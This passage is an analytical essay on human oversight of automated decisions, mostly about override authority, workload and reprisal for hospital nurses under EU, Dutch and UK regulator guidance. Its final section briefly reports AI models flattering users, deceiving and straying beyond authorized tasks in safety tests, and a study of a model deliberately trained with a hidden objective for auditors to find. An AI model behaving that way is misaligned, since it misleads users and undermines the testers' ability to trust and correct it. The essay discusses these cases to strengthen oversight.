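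| Protection | Limits on the use of override logs | Her manager can look up her personal override count | Always |

### Authority

People can have authority without knowing how to use it. *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a draft that the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) released for consultation in March 2025, describes a manager who gets an automated alert about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the software has linked the alert to the wrong person, but has never received instructions for changing the record. A written list of what people may override should therefore also explain how to do it.

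The organization must also give someone power over the output itself. In 2020 the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so it could not have corrected any faults it found in the grades.

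Whether an override should take effect at once depends on what could happen during the wait for a review. The hospital can let a nurse hold a discharge immediately and have a doctor check the decision afterward. It can reasonably require a second opinion before she dismisses a sepsis alert, provided that someone can give one within minutes at any hour.

The EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions. It also recommends a documented tie-breaker for cases where a person disagrees with a system that reports high confidence. A tie-breaker is sensible, but the hospital also has to decide what happens to the patient until someone breaks the tie. If the software's answer stands in the meantime, the person who disagrees still needs someone else's consent to override it.

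A nurse will hesitate to halt the software if doing so leaves her colleagues with no way to do their work. Suppose it makes thirty recommendations a morning, and a doctor needs ten minutes to assess each patient without it. A halt would take five hours of a doctor's time, and the hospital should know in advance which doctor would have that time. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests agreeing on a fallback and on how long it will stand in for the system while developers fix the fault. For software that suggests replies to customers, the fallback is for the agent to write the reply.

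The restart rule matters most when a fault is hard to see. On the surgical ward, somebody who doesn't need the beds should check the software before it goes back into use.

### Time

The Dutch draft says that no single amount of time is right for every review. It suggests that an organization run through the process several times with its reviewers, using artificial cases if necessary, to see how long they usually take. The hospital can use the result to calculate the staffing it needs.

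Suppose accepting a recommendation properly takes three minutes and overriding one takes twenty. A nurse who receives thirty recommendations and overrides two needs 28 × 3 + 2 × 20 = 124 minutes. If the hospital budgets three minutes for each, she has 90 minutes, and the other 34 must come from patient care or her lunch break. On a bad day with five overrides, she needs 175 minutes. A fixed time allowance large enough for such days would waste time on ordinary ones, so it is better to reduce the number of cases she must review whenever overrides rise.

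The EDPS checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift and for operators to have no other tasks while they oversee a system. The second rule suits someone who reviews account suspensions all day, but a ward nurse can't stop looking after her patients. The hospital could instead set aside a period each morning when a colleague answers her calls.

A ban on adherence targets also has to cover targets that discourage overrides without mentioning agreement. In one of the Dutch draft's examples, a company that handles claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favor too often. If the software recommends rejecting most claims, a reviewer who follows this instruction will seldom override the software, even though nobody measures how often she agrees with it.

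The EDPS also suggests using the frequency of overrides as a performance indicator and reporting it to management. The frequency is useful for judging the system, but an organization shouldn't use it to judge individuals. A minimum number of overrides would be nearly as bad as a maximum, because a nurse who was below the minimum near the end of the year would start rejecting good recommendations.

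### Protection

Regulators are less thorough about reprisal than about authority. The EDPS checklist expressly rules out reprisal for halting a system, but its item on overriding covers only whether the task description mentions that possibility. A hospital could therefore satisfy both items while lowering a nurse's rating for each override. According to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, the EDPS's 2025 report goes further and says that operators should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions. A hospital needs this broader protection because nurses override systems far more often than they halt them.

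The Dutch draft says that an organization shouldn't punish a reviewer for making a mistake, but that incorrect decisions may still have consequences. These statements are compatible if the consequences are feedback and training, but they conflict if a reviewer can get a lower rating for a careful override that turned out badly.

The threat of reprisal can begin during training. The Dutch draft cites research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska on Poland's job centers, where a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned staff during the pilot not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". After that, no one had to discipline counselors to discourage corrections. The draft therefore calls for training to state explicitly that rejecting an output won't have negative consequences. ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* calls for the same assurance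 but warns that policies and training alone can't give staff the confidence to reject outputs, which also depends on the organization's culture.

Nurses on short contracts need particular attention because a hospital can get rid of them by not renewing their contracts. If managers don't renew the contract of a nurse who overrode the software in the previous six months, the hospital could require them to record why and have someone outside her line of management read the explanation. Whether outside review is worth the effort depends on what the nurse could lose as well as on the danger to patients. Ward managers can usually handle a complaint about an unpleasant remark, but someone outside the ward should review a decision that ends her employment.

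Override logs name everyone who disagreed with the system, which makes the logs useful but also puts those people at risk of reprisal. The ICO's audit toolkit calls for a log of overrides with the reasons for each, and the EDPS wants organizations to record and analyze all of them. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. If only the patient safety office sees names, managers can still have totals, except where a group is so small that a total could identify someone, such as a ward with three nurses.

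The ICO also wants organizations to be able to overturn decisions if there is a "rogue" reviewer, and organizations can't identify one without individual records. The safety office could look for rogue reviewers, and it could judge them more fairly if reviewers also gave reasons for a random sample of their acceptances. Both the ICO and the Dutch authority say reviewers should be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it.

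### How far the regulators' advice goes

None of this advice gives an overseer a claim against her employer. The EDPS wrote its checklist for the EU's own institutions to assess themselves, and states that it isn't a formal test of compliance. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, published its final guidance in July 2025 and describes it in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) as practical help for organizations. The final text covers manageable workloads, genuine authority to override and monitoring of override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

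The British guidance is still changing. A law passed in 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft chapter on automated decision-making (ADM), gives five criteria for such involvement. A reviewer should assess the decision while the assessment can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system, and take the relevant data into account. The criteria leave out caseload and penalties, which the ICO covers in its toolkit and older guidance. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the draft will inform a statutory code of practice. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated November 13, still calls the regulator's guidance on the subject "forthcoming". This would be a good time to restore caseload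 and penalties to the criteria.

Under the draft, a reviewer should meet the criteria for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. Many employers fall short of this. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports inconsistent implementation, and ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes how human involvement can vary within one recruitment process. For example, a hiring manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but may reject another with a click because of a low score.

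An employer that can't give reviewers enough time for every case can instead admit that the decisions are automated. British law allows this with some restrictions. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the employer must then give people information about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain a human review. The reviewers still need authority and protection, but they have fewer cases to review, and the employer doesn't claim that anyone checked the rest. But people who don't know how to object may lose out, so this is a poor arrangement for discharging patients.

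### What an override count can show

An inspector can tell from documents whether a hospital has a written list or an adherence target, but must also look at what nurses do to find out whether they feel free to use their authority.

The simplest check is to work out roughly how many overrides there should be and compare this with the log. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The nurses notice 60% of the errors and override all of those, and they mistakenly override 2% of the 950 correct recommendations. The expected number of overrides is

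50 × 0.60 + 950 × 0.02 = 30 + 19 = 49

If the nurses decide each case independently, chance would typically move this total up or down by five or six. If the log contained only five overrides, that would be far too few to attribute to chance.

If the software made 50 errors, nurses corrected at most five of them by overriding, according to the log, and at least 45 got past this safeguard. Better software can't explain the low count, because nurses who mistakenly override 2% of correct recommendations would produce 20 overrides even if the software made no errors. The nurses must therefore be less ready to override than the inspector assumed.

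An inspector couldn't tell from a count of five overrides whether the nurses were afraid. Like the staff of offices B and C in the earlier example, they may miss errors or keep quiet about them. They may also deal with bad recommendations without using the button, for example by asking a friendly doctor to see the patient.

Finding the expected 49 wouldn't prove that oversight was working, because all 49 could be mistaken. Even if the inspector's assumptions were right, 20 errors would still reach patients. If the hospital learned that the inspector was looking for 49, it could produce that number by asking nurses for a few more.

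To use this check, someone must find out how many recommendations were wrong. The EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%, and including different kinds of outcome, which would help catch the recruiter who carefully considers only the successful candidates. But a 10% sample of 1,000 recommendations would contain only about five errors, and finding five errors in 100 is consistent with about 16 to 113 errors in the full thousand. Under the same assumptions about the nurses, the expected number of overrides would then be between 29 and 86. A log with five overrides would still be alarming, but the inspector could conclude very little from one with 35.

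### Planting errors and asking in private

A better check is to give reviewers recommendations that the inspector already knows are wrong. The EDPS calls this anomaly injection, while the Dutch and British regulators call it mystery shopping. Researchers have used similar designs to study automation bias. In a 2023 study described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions and were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

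A planted error on its own has the same weakness as the override count. If a nurse lets the error through, nobody can tell whether she missed it or noticed it and didn't act. For each case, the inspector therefore needs a record of the formal action her employer can see and a separate record of her private judgment, hidden from her employer.

Suppose an inspector plants 40 errors over several months. The nurses privately mark 26 as wrong but override only nine of those. Training in spotting errors might help with the 14 they missed, but it won't help with the 17 they recognized and did not override. It could even widen the gap between the errors nurses recognize and those they override, as the table shows.

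| | Privately marked wrong | Overridden | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Better at spotting errors, equally reluctant to act | 34 | 12 | 22 |
| No better at spotting errors, but act on 80% of those they spot | 26 | 21 | 5 |

Training would lead to three more overrides, while making it easier for nurses to act on the errors they already see would lead to twelve. A hospital that responds to every missed error with another course on automation bias may be spending its money on the smaller problem.

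Fear may explain only part of the gap of 17. A nurse may have had no time to override, failed to get consent, or thought that a doctor would catch the error anyway. She may also have been only 55% sure that a recommendation was wrong, which was enough for her to mark it but not to override it. The private form should therefore ask how confident she was and what stopped her. To test one explanation, the hospital could remove one obstacle, such as the consent rule, on some wards and repeat the exercise.

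Nurses also have to give private judgments on correct recommendations. Otherwise a nurse who marked everything as wrong would appear to have detected all 40 errors.

The test works only if nurses trust that the private form is confidential. A frightened nurse who suspects her manager will read it will mark the recommendation as correct, and the inspector will count her among those who didn't notice the error. The gap would then look smallest in the hospitals where fear is worst. A university or another outside body should collect the forms and report only totals. For the same reason, the EDPS's advice to document how accurately and quickly operators respond in each exercise is risky if their managers receive individual results.

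The planted errors must not harm anyone. The EDPS recommends them only where they won't affect individuals or impair the operators' performance. On the surgical ward, a doctor would have a list of the false recommendations and stop each one before the patient left. The errors should also resemble real ones, since a nurse will spot another patient's name more easily than a plausible but premature discharge. Forty errors are enough to reveal a large gap but not to measure it precisely. If each case is independent, the true share of recognized errors that nurses let through could be from about 44% to 83%.

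### Do people who override get worse ratings?

Neither of these checks can establish whether the hospital punishes overrides. To find out, an inspector can compare what later happens to nurses who override with what happens to nurses who rarely do. Suppose reviewers outside the ward first judge whether each override was justified, and the hospital rates its nurses from 1 to 5.

| | Average rating before | Average rating a year later |
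| --- | --- | --- |
| Nurses whose overrides were mostly justified | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Nurses whose overrides were mostly mistaken | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Nurses who rarely override | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Ratings fell by 0.4 points for both groups of nurses who override, so the hospital seems to penalize disagreement whether or not it helps patients. If ratings had fallen only for the nurses whose overrides didn't help, the hospital might have been responding to poor judgment, though it would still have to show that it hadn't punished nurses for mistakes they made despite being careful.

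Other differences between the groups could produce the same figures. Nurses who override often may work on busier wards, where everyone's rating is falling, or for a manager who rates everyone low. Secure, well-regarded nurses may override more because they have less to fear, which could hide a penalty. A nurse who knows her rating is about to fall may also stop caring what her manager thinks and override more, so that the lower rating causes the overrides. Comparing nurses on the same ward who had similar earlier ratings removes some of these problems, but not all.

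A fault in the software can provide a fairer comparison. If it makes many more errors in March than in April, nurses who happened to work more shifts in March will have had more reason to override, whatever their skill or temperament. Lower ratings for those nurses a year later would be good evidence of a penalty for overriding, as long as March wasn't unusual in other ways.

The inspector must also include people who have left. A nurse whose contract the hospital didn't renew has no later rating, so an average of current staff would leave out the most serious reprisals. The comparison will also show no reprisals if everyone is too frightened to override, because there are no overrides to punish. Finding no reprisals is therefore reassuring only if the planted errors show that nurses act on what they notice.

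### Who can hold back an AI model?

The same requirements apply to staff who test an AI model before its developer releases it. Holding back a release is a kind of halt that affects every future user at once, and it may cost the developer far more than an empty bed costs a hospital.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later wrote, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its other tests and trials with users had gone well. The testers needed the power to hold the release, or at least a rule that their doubts had to be resolved first. Better detection or more courage would not have changed the outcome, since they had already noticed a problem and reported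 it. OpenAI could, however, fall back on the previous version.

OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal's report described deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

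Jain's statement explains why OpenAI shelved Astra, but it doesn't show whether Jain made, recommended or only announced the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which covers severe risks, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured that October, Delaware's attorney general announced that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent would have the power to halt a release. If these arrangements still applied in September 2026, the testers could recommend a hold but couldn't impose one.

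The Astra decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes delay a product because of safety tests. It is weaker evidence of the testers' standing, because the executives may have agreed with them. Standing matters most when the testers want to wait and the chief executive wants to launch.

A developer could give testers real authority by requiring their approval before a model can launch. The board could overrule them in writing, which would at least show who had accepted the risk. If the testers block a launch, someone outside the product team should decide whether the fault is gone, using tests that the developers haven't trained the model to pass. The testers also need a launch date that moves if testing takes longer than planned. Withdrawing a model that customers already depend on is harder, and the developer has to keep an older version ready for them.

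Protection has to cover shares as well as salaries, since shares can make up much of an AI researcher's pay. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel former employees' vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement that barred them from criticizing the company. OpenAI said it had never done this, and it dropped the terms. California's SB 53 protects employees who report certain risks, but it might not help a tester who only refuses to approve a model, since a refusal may not count as a report.

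Developers can also plant errors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found the objective. The exercise measured detection but didn't require anyone to delay a product. A developer could also test standing by asking each tester privately whether a real model was ready, then comparing the answers with the team's formal recommendation. With a team of five, even the totals could reveal someone's answer, so an outside body would have to hold the answers.

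For Astra, OpenAI could settle the question of authority more simply by publishing which position held the final decision and whether the person in it could have released the model against the testers' advice.
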